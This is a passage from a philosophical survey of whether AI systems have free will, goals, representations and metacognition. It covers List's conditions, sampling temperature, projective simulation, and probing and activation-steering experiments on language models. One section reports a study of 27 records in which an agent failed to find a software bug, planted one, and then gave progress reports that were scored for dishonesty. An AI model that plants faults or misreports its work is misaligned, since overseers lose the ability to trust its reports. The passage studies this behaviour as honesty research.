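*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) nevertheless includes alternatives in its definition of free will, because people ordinarily think that someone who chooses freely could have chosen otherwise. The revised version from March 2025 discusses Dennett's example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett considers this a free choice without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

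### List's three conditions

List assumes that three conditions are necessary for free will and together sufficient:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

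A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three, but a sleepwalker does not. List does not require the power to break the laws of nature or control over everything that shaped one's character, since nobody has either.

List argues that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and desires assumes that the system has several options, evaluates them, and picks one on that basis. For instance, when political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another.

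It is harder to see how a deterministic program could have alternatives. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a program is looking for the exit of a maze, and its memory can be in one of two exact states, u₁ and u₂, which differ by a single bit. In both, it has the same goal and the same information, including that both corridors lead to the exit. Its code is deterministic:

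u₁ → turn left

u₂ → turn right

The exact state of the program's memory determines which way it turns, but its goal and information alone leave either turn possible. List holds that the possibilities left open by the goal and information are the ones that matter for choice, because choosing belongs to the level at which we describe something as an agent.

By this reasoning a tossed coin has alternatives too, since the fact that someone tossed it leaves both heads and tails open. List can reply that heads and tails are not options for a coin because it has no goals. That is true, but it means that the argument rests mostly on intentional agency, and that a system with intentional agency needs little more to have alternatives.

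A determinist could also object that the maze program has alternatives only because the description leaves something out. Similarly, a prisoner's beliefs and desires might not rule out her leaving the cell, but she can't leave if someone has locked the door. But any good explanation of what the prisoner does would mention the locked door, whereas a good explanation of what the program does usually wouldn't mention a stray bit of memory. Steward would not accept this defence, because two-way powers, as she understands them, require that nothing at any level has already settled which way the program will turn.

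For causal control, List relies on the difference-making account of causation he developed with Menzies. On this account, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm if he wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

Christian List attributes free will to an AI system as a whole, not to the computer it runs on, just as we attribute it to a person and not to her brain. He answers the objection that many systems do nothing until someone prompts them by comparing such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is suspended until it wakes.

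### Voyager and an assassin drone

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies List's conditions to Voyager and to Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone, and concludes that both have "functional free will". A system has functional free will if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Martela doesn't claim that Voyager or Spitenik is conscious, or that their intentions interrupt the physical chain of causes.

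Voyager fits the conditions fairly well. It proposes tasks based on what it has and lacks, and it could have proposed others. The tasks also affect what it does, since it found far fewer items when Wang and colleagues gave it random tasks instead. Someone hiding from the drone would learn little from a list of its weights, and would do better to ask where it would look next if it wanted to find her.

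In Aalto University's press release about the study, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says we need to assume such agents have free will to understand how they work. Saying that they actually have it is a further claim, because what we need to assume may depend on how much we know.

List denies that a chess computer has free will, because we could describe it without mentioning choice, as a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next. But GPT-4, which Voyager runs on, also has such a rule, since its weights determine a probability for every possible next token. If the existence of a rule is enough to make talk of choice unnecessary, Voyager doesn't have free will either. If people must also be able to use the rule to understand the system, a strong chess program may well have free will, because its opponents can't work through its calculations and have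 to ask what it is threatening. List admits that we might need the idea of choice even to state the chess computer's rule, because we may have to mention the scores it maximises.

A strict reading of Martela's test also implies that Voyager could lose its free will without changing, if researchers came to understand GPT-4 well enough to explain its output without mentioning goals. List's 2025 revision avoids this. In 2024 he required that it be indispensable to view the system as a choosing agent, but he now requires only good explanatory reasons to do so. He also suggests treating a successful explanation as evidence that a system has free will, not as what makes its will free.

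On this version, the step from "we must assume it" to "it has it" is an inference to the best explanation, like inferring that gravity exists from the motion of the planets. Such an inference can be reasonable and still wrong, and it has to explain each piece of behaviour better than the alternatives do. For example, Voyager gives up on a task after four failed rounds, and a line in the harness that sets this limit explains the behaviour better than a loss of patience does. No such line explains why Voyager tried to get a stone pickaxe next, so the case for a goal is stronger there.

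*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, distinguishes functional autonomy from free will and cites evidence that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. This is a reason to be careful with the phrase "free will", which may suggest more than Martela means. But a survey of what people mean by the phrase can't show whether Voyager makes choices.

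### How sampling works

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the program around it turns the scores into probabilities. If option i has score sᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

T is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. With only two options, whose scores differ by d, the probability of the favoured one is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). Lowering the temperature makes the program choose the favoured option more often. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program takes the option with the highest score.

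| Temperature | Favourite leads by 2 | Favourite leads by 0.1 | Scores equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | Almost 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Always chosen | Always chosen | Needs another rule |

Programs can also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Top-k sampling with k set to 2 keeps the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first.

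Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in every part of Voyager except the one that proposes tasks, where they used 0.1 to make the tasks more varied. At 0.1, random sampling has little effect unless the top tokens have very similar scores.

Sampling doesn't necessarily make a program indeterministic either. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number called the seed, so the same seed will produce the same text again. Sampling also probably isn't what would give a system the power to choose. If it were, an engineer could remove that power by lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0, even though the model would still score any given set of options the same way.

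### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees about the draw and goes on to argue that language models are not responsible for what they produce:

1. Moral responsibility requires agency that can bear commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the system itself, and a capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
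3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own.

Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible, because they don't commit themselves to actions. A woman who intends to keep a promise understands herself as committed to a future action, and can tell later whether she kept that commitment. A person who injures someone during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment, so we don't blame him. Random sampling can't give a model this kind of commitment, because it varies the output without making the model its author. Keshet thinks that step-by-step reasoning doesn't help either. A program may generate several answers and pick the most frequent, but that doesn't mean the model endorses the answer as its own conclusion.

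Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but something before the draw might be one. Suppose a model is planning a journey, and "train" and "bus" start with equal scores. The model then looks up the timetable and writes that the trains are on strike. The score for "bus" is now 8 higher than the score for "train", which raises the probability of "bus" from 0.5 to 0.9997, so the draw will almost certainly select it. If any part of this is a choice, it is the process that changed the scores.

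Compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world, would look at that process. Keshet agrees that free will doesn't require indeterminism, but argues that models fail even the compatibilist's conditions because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their behaviour. A compatibilist can answer that a mechanism may be both statistical and responsive to reasons. "Statistical" describes the form of the output and how training arrived at the weights, whereas responsiveness depends on how the output would change if the reasons did. Testing for it requires varying the reasons, as in the tests with the medical record. Keshet argues from how models are built and doesn't run such tests.

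Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists usually include a state's relations to other internal states in its causal role, so they can agree that matching someone's outputs isn't enough. A system that looked up stored answers in a vast list might match them and still have no beliefs. Calling a model an input-output mapping therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because that description leaves out what happens between input and output. The next section discusses whether a model's internal states could be about the world.

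Keshet also states that training doesn't use sampling, because the model learns to predict text that people have already written. This is true of training on text, but in training by reward the program scores sampled outputs, so the model's later tendencies partly reflect the results of its own earlier outputs.

The claim about commitment is more convincing. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. A person who did this would owe us an explanation. But the dog that steals a sausage never commits to anything and still acts, so a lack of commitments wouldn't show that models don't act. At most, it would show that they aren't responsible for what they do.

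### A random walk through memory

Briegel and Müller give chance a much larger role. Their agent uses projective simulation, a method that Hans Briegel developed with Gemma De las Cuevas. *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom* (Briegel, 2012) had presented the method as a way to reconcile freedom with the idea that physical law governs every part of an agent's body.

The agent's memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of past experience. A perception activates a clip, which activates another at random, and so on until a clip triggers a movement. *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) describes the clips' contents as considerations, so the sequence of clips resembles a person's thoughts moving from one consideration to the next. The agent can also vary its clips and form new ones, which lets it imagine episodes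 that never happened.

Each link from clip i to clip j has a weight h(i, j). The probability of moving from i to j is that link's share of the total weight of the links leaving i:

p(j | i) = h(i, j) / Σₖ h(i, k)

After each action, the agent updates its weights:

h(i, j) ← h(i, j) − γ(h(i, j) − 1) + λ

Here λ is the reward, which goes only to the links the agent has just used, and γ sets how fast the agent forgets. All weights start at 1 and drift back towards 1 without further reward.

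In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) illustrates the rules with an invasion game. An attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and the defender has to move the same way to block it. The defender doesn't know what the arrows mean, so when it first sees a right arrow, it goes right with probability 1/2. If each success earns a reward of 1 and the defender never forgets, this probability rises to 2/3 after one success and to 10/11, or about 0.91, after nine.

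Forgetting limits how well the defender can learn. If γ is 0.1, the weight of a link can't rise above 11, so the probability can't exceed 11/12 however long the training lasts. But forgetting also helps the defender recover sooner if the attacker starts pointing the wrong way. Without it, a defender that had succeeded 99 times would try the other direction only about once in a hundred moves.

### Whether learned chance is control or luck

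In van Inwagen's replay argument, we imagine that God returns the universe to exactly the same state many times and lets events run on. Suppose the defender has had nine successes, and God replays its next response to a right arrow 11,000 times. It goes right in about 10,000 replays and left in the other 1,000, and nothing about the defender beforehand distinguishes the two groups. The direction it actually went then seems to be a matter of luck.

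Briegel and Müller reply that this argument treats the agent as a place where chance events happen and ignores the process inside it. They agree that an agent that worked out its probabilities and then tossed a coin would be leaving the decision to something other than itself. In their model, the agent instead takes random steps through its own memory, along links weighted by its past actions and their results. Each step is undetermined but, they argue, not an accident. They add that the replay may not be well defined for a real agent, since a cosmic ray might strike it in one replay and not in another.

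Their reply shows that the defender's tendency to go right belongs to the defender. It works less well for the particular outcome, because they concede that nothing explains why the agent took one step through memory rather than another. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025) makes a similar objection about people, asking why anyone would want the power to act against what her character, desires and deliberation determine. Such a power would separate her from her choice. The defender in the invasion game also gains control as chance loses influence, and chance would have no influence on what a perfect defender does.

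Chance is still useful to a learning agent. The two-action learner in the previous section needed to explore before it could discover that the payoffs had swapped, and Briegel and Müller's agent also uses randomness to create new options. But a fixed rule for generating numbers would serve these purposes almost as well. Briegel and Müller accept this and say that such a rule would add nothing to our understanding of what the agent does. This is very close to List's view that the possibilities that matter are those at the level of the agent. Their model is therefore a better argument that an agent can use randomness than that the randomness must be genuine.

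If genuine randomness is required, existing devices can supply it by generating random numbers from single photons or decaying atoms. Connecting one to Voyager would make its future physically undetermined but give it no more control. Steward could agree, because she requires the agent itself to settle what happens, and here the photon or atom would settle it.

Räz thinks that learning distinguishes agents from other systems, whether or not the world is deterministic. He compares the learning defender with one that an engineer has wired to respond correctly from the start and one that always moves at random. The wired defender plays perfectly, but its engineer determined everything it does, and the random one only generates random moves. The learning defender's move probabilities come from its own interactions with the attacker, so Räz counts its later moves as actions, though very rudimentary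 ones. He doesn't count its earliest moves, and he likewise accepts that people are not agents when they are born.

A language model also takes a kind of random walk when the program samples its output, because each token changes the probabilities of later ones. Briegel and Müller distinguish randomness in an agent's movements, which makes the agent erratic, from randomness in its memory, which can produce options before the agent acts. By this distinction, sampling is more useful while a model is writing out its reasoning than when it issues a command. The comparison is only partial, because rewards alter the projective-simulation agent's weights throughout its life, whereas a frozen model can rely only on its transcript.

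### Breaking ties

In the table, equal scores give each option a probability of 0.5 at every temperature above 0, so chance alone decides. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, think that ties reveal an important difference between people and machines. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines a woman with equally good reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. Tossing a coin seems the wrong way to make such an important decision. According to Chang, she can instead decide that her secret love of sequins will count as her reason for choosing the trapeze. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason because it gets its force from an act of will. By committing herself to it, the woman partly makes herself into a certain kind of person.

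Swanepoel and Corks compare this with programs in which several neural networks vote on how to classify something. Eleven networks can't tie when they decide whether a tumour is benign or cancerous, but with three species of animal to choose from they might split five, five and one. The program can then break the tie in four ways:

- **Logic:** it picks the category that was more common in the training data.
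- **Mathematics:** it compares how confident the networks were, or finds the most similar known example.
- **An arbitrary rule:** it follows the network with the lowest index number.
- **Randomness:** it draws a number.

None of these creates a reason. Swanepoel and Corks contrast them with a manager choosing between two equally good job applicants, who makes one applicant's membership of a debating club her reason for hiring him. They conclude that current AI lacks this feature of agency, the ability to create a reason.

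Willing a reason can't be necessary for agency in general. Steward's hungry cat starts on one of two bowls without willing a reason to prefer it, and eating from that bowl is still the cat's own action. It also isn't obvious that the manager has done more than pick someone and think of a justification afterwards. If Chang is right that willing a reason is a way of committing oneself, doing so should at least affect what the manager does later, for example by making her take debating seriously the next time she hires.

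The programs that Swanepoel and Corks describe only sort things into categories. A language model choosing between the two applicants could easily mention the debating club. To test whether this was more than a justification, an experimenter could first run the model many times with different seeds. If it chose each applicant about half the time and always gave a reason in his favour, the random draw probably came before the reason. The experimenter could then leave one decision in the transcript and present two new applicants, only one of whom debates. If the model favoured the debater more often than it did without that transcript, it would be treating its earlier reason as a precedent, which is at least part of what Chang means by commitment.

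## Representation of the world and of goals

A model that hires one debater and then favours the next might be following a precedent or repeating a word that the transcript made more likely. To follow a precedent, it would need an internal state that represents its earlier decision and guides its current one.

The standard theory of action requires an agent to have beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how the agent wants things to be. Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the man's list has "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective writes "butter" for that purchase, the mistake is in the detective's list.

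Voyager's prompt represents both the world and the goal in plain English. One part describes the player's belongings and another gives the current task. If the task is to craft a stone pickaxe and the player has none, the program tries to change the belongings to fit the task. These descriptions are part of the harness, so they don't show whether GPT-4 has similar representations inside it.

The best reason to require representation is that people pursue things that are absent or don't exist. A woman who opens the fridge to get milk may find none. The missing milk can't have caused her to open the fridge, but a state that represented milk could have.

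### What the bacterium does without

*E. coli* doesn't seem to need a state of this kind. Its receptors bind sugar that is already touching the cell, and its brief memory of earlier concentrations is just a slower chemical process that adjusts those receptors. Defenders of minimal agency can explain each step by chemistry and see no benefit in adding that the cell represents food. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly proposed building machines that behave intelligently with no internal representation at all (Fenoglio, 2026, *Asymmetric Communication*).

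Whether the bacterium really lacks representations depends on what they are. An internal state is usually thought to represent something if it meets three conditions:

- **It carries information.** Knowing the state r changes the probability of some fact W, so P(W | r) ≠ P(W).
- **It can be wrong.** The state can occur when what it stands for is not the case.
- **The system uses it.** The state affects what the system does because of the information it carries.

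The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. A thermostat comes closer to representing something, because its metal strip both carries information about the room's temperature and controls the heater. The strip can also give a false reading, since a candle held under it makes it bend as if the whole room were warm.

But the strip is wrong only if it represents the temperature of the room. If it represents its own temperature, it is right even above the candle. The same problem arises when the bacterium swims towards a chemical it can't digest. Its internal state is wrong if it means "more food" but correct if it means "more of this chemical". A representation can be wrong only if there is a standard of correctness, and philosophers disagree about where that standard comes from.

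Someone who thinks the bacterium acts can therefore say either that it has very simple representations or that some agents don't need representations. It seems reasonable that a creature that responds only to what is touching it could be an agent without them, but this is much less plausible for a system that plans to make a pickaxe.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a simple program that they train to predict some fact from a network's activations. For a list of activations h, a common probe computes:

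P(fact is true) = 1/(1 + e^−(v·h + c))

Researchers train the probe by fitting the numbers v and c to examples with known answers. If the probe then succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about the fact.

A network may contain information that it does not use. Suppose a network that detects cats has two internal units. One is on when the photograph shows a cat, and the other is on when the photograph was taken indoors. The output depends only on the cat unit, because the weight from the indoor unit is 0. A probe could detect perfectly whether a photograph was taken indoors, but switching the indoor unit on or off would not change the output. To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

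*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through small mazes printed as text. Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's position and the goal's, as well as plans several moves long.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested whether the same model's moves matched the beliefs their probes found. They examined 3,194 decisions in a maze with a key and a locked door. They used the model's choices to estimate how much it valued each position, then calculated the gap, which is the value it lost by not making the best move according to those beliefs. Suppose the probes give a 90 percent chance that the goal is one step to the right and a 10 percent chance that it is one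 step to the left. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and anything else 0, moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.1, so the gap for moving left is 0.8.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model wrote out its reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. Clearer beliefs do not explain this drop, because the probes' accuracy in predicting the model's exact position, tested on situations they had not been trained on, also fell, from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway.

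The gap depends on a poor estimate of what the model valued. With four moves to choose from, the estimate predicted 29.2 percent of new moves before the model reasoned and 45.2 percent afterwards. The interventions are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted written reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations had much less effect, even where probes could easily read information from them. Either the model relied more on the text than on those activations, or the edits missed other copies of the information.

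### Whether beliefs drive a model's answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had more success with changing activations. They tested one of the possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed in 2023. This indicator requires agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, and a strong disposition to update beliefs in response to metacognitive monitoring. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious.

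The study used two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. In the study, a belief is a representation of a concept that arises inside the model in response to an input and guides what the model does, whether or not the belief is true. An action is the model's final answer, which it gives after reasoning in writing. One question was where George Auriol worked. The correct answer in the study's data is Paris, but the prompt could claim that it was London.

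To identify a belief, the researchers took the model's activations at one point in its reasoning and substituted them for the activations of "x" in a separate run of the same model on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, they counted the copied activations as encoding Paris. They repeated this at many positions and layers (the successive stages at which a model processes each token). An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of copied activations that encoded it. If 60 percent encode Paris and 20 percent encode London, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in favour of Paris.

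The table gives the median difference over 300 factual questions. A positive number means that the correct answer dominated.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as a fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
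| The false answer, and advice to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, and advice to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning London had a small effect, but claiming that Auriol worked there had a large one, so the measure detects more than the presence of a word. The source's reliability also mattered. In a second task, the models had to identify what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". The effects were in the same direction but weaker.

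The dominant belief usually matched the model's answer. To test whether it also influenced the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added them at every tenth step of its reasoning. They counted a trial as a success if this shifted the model's scores for the two answers in the intended direction, which would happen half the time by chance.

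| Task and answer strengthened | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, false answer | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| Facts, correct answer | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Pronouns, implausible answer | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Pronouns, plausible answer | 73.5% | 71.4% |

The scores can shift without changing which answer ranks first, so these are not the percentages of answers that changed. But they are good evidence that the models use the states. It is less clear that the states are beliefs. A state might represent London without representing that Auriol worked there, and strengthening it could still favour the answer "London". A better test would be to add the same activations while the model answers a different question about Auriol, such as which country he worked in. If the model now believed that he had worked in London, it should say England.

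Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models could report their own beliefs. They sorted belief dominance into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 questions with these labels, and told it only that the labels were scores of its brain's activation. The model then had to label new questions, where guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. On factual questions, Gemma scored 42 to 48 percent and Llama 46 to 54 percent. On pronouns, Gemma scored 39 to 43 percent, but Llama's 34 to 35 percent was not reliably better than guessing.

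A model could do this by noticing patterns in the wording of the questions, so Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the wording the same and added activations encoding the false answer. Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" for 47 percent of factual questions, up from 17 percent, so its reports evidently depended partly on its internal state. The same intervention shifted Llama's reports on factual questions but not on pronouns. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and leave open how models might use such monitoring to revise their beliefs, as the indicator requires.

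### Concepts that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models. Their method finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that tends to make the model say that word now or later. They calculate how a slight change in the activations h at one layer affects those at the final layer, and average the result over a thousand texts:

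J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into words gives one pattern per word. This method starts from how activations affect the model's output, whereas a probe finds whatever correlates with a concept. A pattern that usually affects the output may not do so in a particular case, so the researchers also swapped patterns and observed the results.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

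Swapping the pattern for France for the one for China similarly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This suggests that different processes in the model use the pattern as standing for a country. Swaps across a wider range of concepts were less reliable, with 76 of 192 succeeding, or 101 at double strength.

Another experiment shows why reading a state is not enough to establish that it guides behaviour. The model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. The pattern representing "Spanish" was about equally readable in all of them. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when that was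 its task, and it still detected a French sentence that interrupted the passage. The pattern therefore guided the model in only some of the tasks in which it could be read, and in the others the model must have used information held elsewhere.

Some of the patterns represent what the model is going to do. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model rhymed it with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The pattern for "fight" was present before the model began the second line. Replacing it with the pattern for "light" produced "Prepared to face the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was choosing words to suit an ending it hadn't yet written. The pattern therefore represented a goal, though a small one that lasted for only one line of verse.

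Gurnee and colleagues also found states with a longer-lasting influence. They trained Haiku 4.5 to express ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then gave it 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, and asked for a progress report without interrupting it to reflect. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 before the training and 0.07 after it. Removing 176 patterns for words to do with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

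The patterns evidently contributed to the honesty. It is harder to say whether they amount to a goal of being honest, because the method lists concepts without showing how they fit together. "Truth", for example, might be part of an aim to tell the truth or of the thought that truth is the topic. The method also misses many concepts that have no single-word name. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which accompanied the paper in July, compares the patterns to the thoughts that people can describe, control and reason with. That comparison concerns what the patterns do, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

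### Where the meaning comes from

John Searle would have accepted all these results but denied that the spider pattern is about spiders. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols can't produce understanding. In his view, the symbols have only derived intentionality, which means they are about something only for the people who read them. A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese.

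A different reply is that Searle's view overstates the role of interpreters. Nobody assigned a meaning to the spider pattern, and Gurnee and colleagues weren't free to choose one. If they had decided that it stood for beetles, they would have wrongly expected the original answer to be 6. Searle could say that they had discovered what the pattern does in the model, not that it means anything to the model. That position is coherent, but it implies that no experiment on a network's behaviour or activations could settle the dispute.

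Fenoglio argues that human practice, rather than the brain, sets the standard of correctness. On this view, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. Language models produce sentences, but only people can hold anyone to them, so only people make those sentences correct or incorrect. Fenoglio holds that improving a model's abilities could not change this by itself, though changing its place in human institutions might.

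This is a plausible account of assertion, but it can't be an account of all representation, because a dog can be wrong about where it buried a bone without taking part in a practice of giving reasons. Similarly, when Voyager writes code for a recipe that doesn't exist, the game rejects the code. People made the game, but nobody has to judge the attempt.

Ruth Millikan derives the standard for correct representation from a state's function, which is roughly the effect that explains why states of its kind have persisted. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from oxygen that would poison them. A bar magnet held nearby may lead them up to their deaths. On Millikan's account, the magnets' alignment represents the direction of safe water because earlier bacteria survived by using it to get there,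 and near the bar magnet it represents that direction wrongly. Her account therefore allows even a bacterium to represent things without anyone interpreting its states.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies Millikan's view of language to language models. Millikan regards words as conventions with their own functions, so a word doesn't get its meaning from the speaker's mental state. If so, a language model's sentences could be meaningful even if it had no mental states. This would answer the objection that its words are meaningless, but it wouldn't show that when a model writes about spiders, anything inside it is about spiders, let alone that the model believes anything.

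To show that, one could extend Millikan's account to the network's internal states, with training in the role of natural selection. Training strengthened the weights that produce the spider pattern because they helped the model predict text about spiders. The pattern's function would then be to indicate spiders, and it would be wrong if it appeared when the text described an ant. But the function can be described in more than one way, as with the bacterium and its indigestible chemical. Training on text rewarded correct predictions of words, so the pattern's function might only be to indicate that words like "web" and "eight" are likely. Training by reward on tasks in the world would strengthen the case for a function that involves more than words. For example, if a model learned to control a robot that removed spiders from a house, its success would depend on where the spiders were.

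### Goals that an observer ascribes

Searle and Millikan are both realists about representation. They hold that whether a system has a goal depends on what is inside it or how that came to be there, not on how anyone describes it. Dennett started from the observer instead. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe his intentional stance as the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, which for some systems gives the best predictions and explanations. Dennett quoted a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program stated this aim, which resulted from many other rules, but knowing it would help an opponent. A strict realist has to call the remark false, or at best a metaphor, whereas Dennett thought it could be true.

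The intentional stance doesn't make every ascription correct. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, as Freire and colleagues report, that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance may only strengthen the illusion. For Dennett, the important question is what the ascription predicts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* summarises a measure based on this idea by MacDermott and colleagues, who score how goal-directed a system is by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour.

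Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor gave a more exact account of ascribing beliefs in 2021. An observer assigns a belief, expressed in probabilities, to each physical state of a machine. The interpretation is consistent if every input changes the machine's state in a way that matches how Bayes' rule would change the belief. Consider a counter that goes up by 1 for each red ball and down by 1 for each blue one. The observer interprets it as trying to work out whether the balls come from an urn that is two-thirds red or one that is two-thirds blue. When the counter is at n, the assigned odds in favour of the red urn are:

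2ⁿ to 1

A red ball is twice as likely to come from the red urn, so drawing one should double the odds, as moving the counter from n to n + 1 does. If the counter sticks at 10, the interpretation is mistaken, because another red ball should double the odds but the counter doesn't move. The interpretation is not unique, because odds of 3ⁿ to 1 would fit the working counter equally well if the urns were three-quarters red and three-quarters blue. Biehl and Virgo extended the approach to goals in 2022 by also requiring the machine's actions to be the best ones given its assigned beliefs and goal.

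The maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B include a case where these views imply different mistakes. When the model needed a key to get through a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone might say that the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys.

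For Dennett, that would be a poor description, since it predicts detours that the model usually didn't make. "It wants to reach the goal, but keys distract it" would be a better one. Under Biehl and Virgo's approach, an observer could suppose that the model gives the key a small value, enough to justify a short detour but not a long one. This would be wrong if the model ignored a key one step away and, with the same beliefs, made a long detour for another. A realist would want to find the state that represents having the key and remove it. If the detours continued, that state did not cause them, even if the supposed goal had predicted the model's moves well.

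## Metacognition and self-knowledge

A model that keeps going out of its way for a useless key would do better if it could notice its mistake and correct it. That would take metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognitive states and using that monitoring to control them. A student who realises she can't remember a chapter is monitoring, and if she rereads it, she is also exercising control. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of monitoring without control: a driverless car with a subsystem that reports faults but can't change how the car drives.

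Having calibrated confidence, having access to one's own internal states, and using either to change one's behaviour are different abilities. A weather forecaster can give accurate probabilities of rain without knowing anything about her own mind, and a patient can know that she is in pain without being able to do anything about it.

### Measuring confidence

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure".

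| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60 | 10 |
| Unsure | 10 | 20 |

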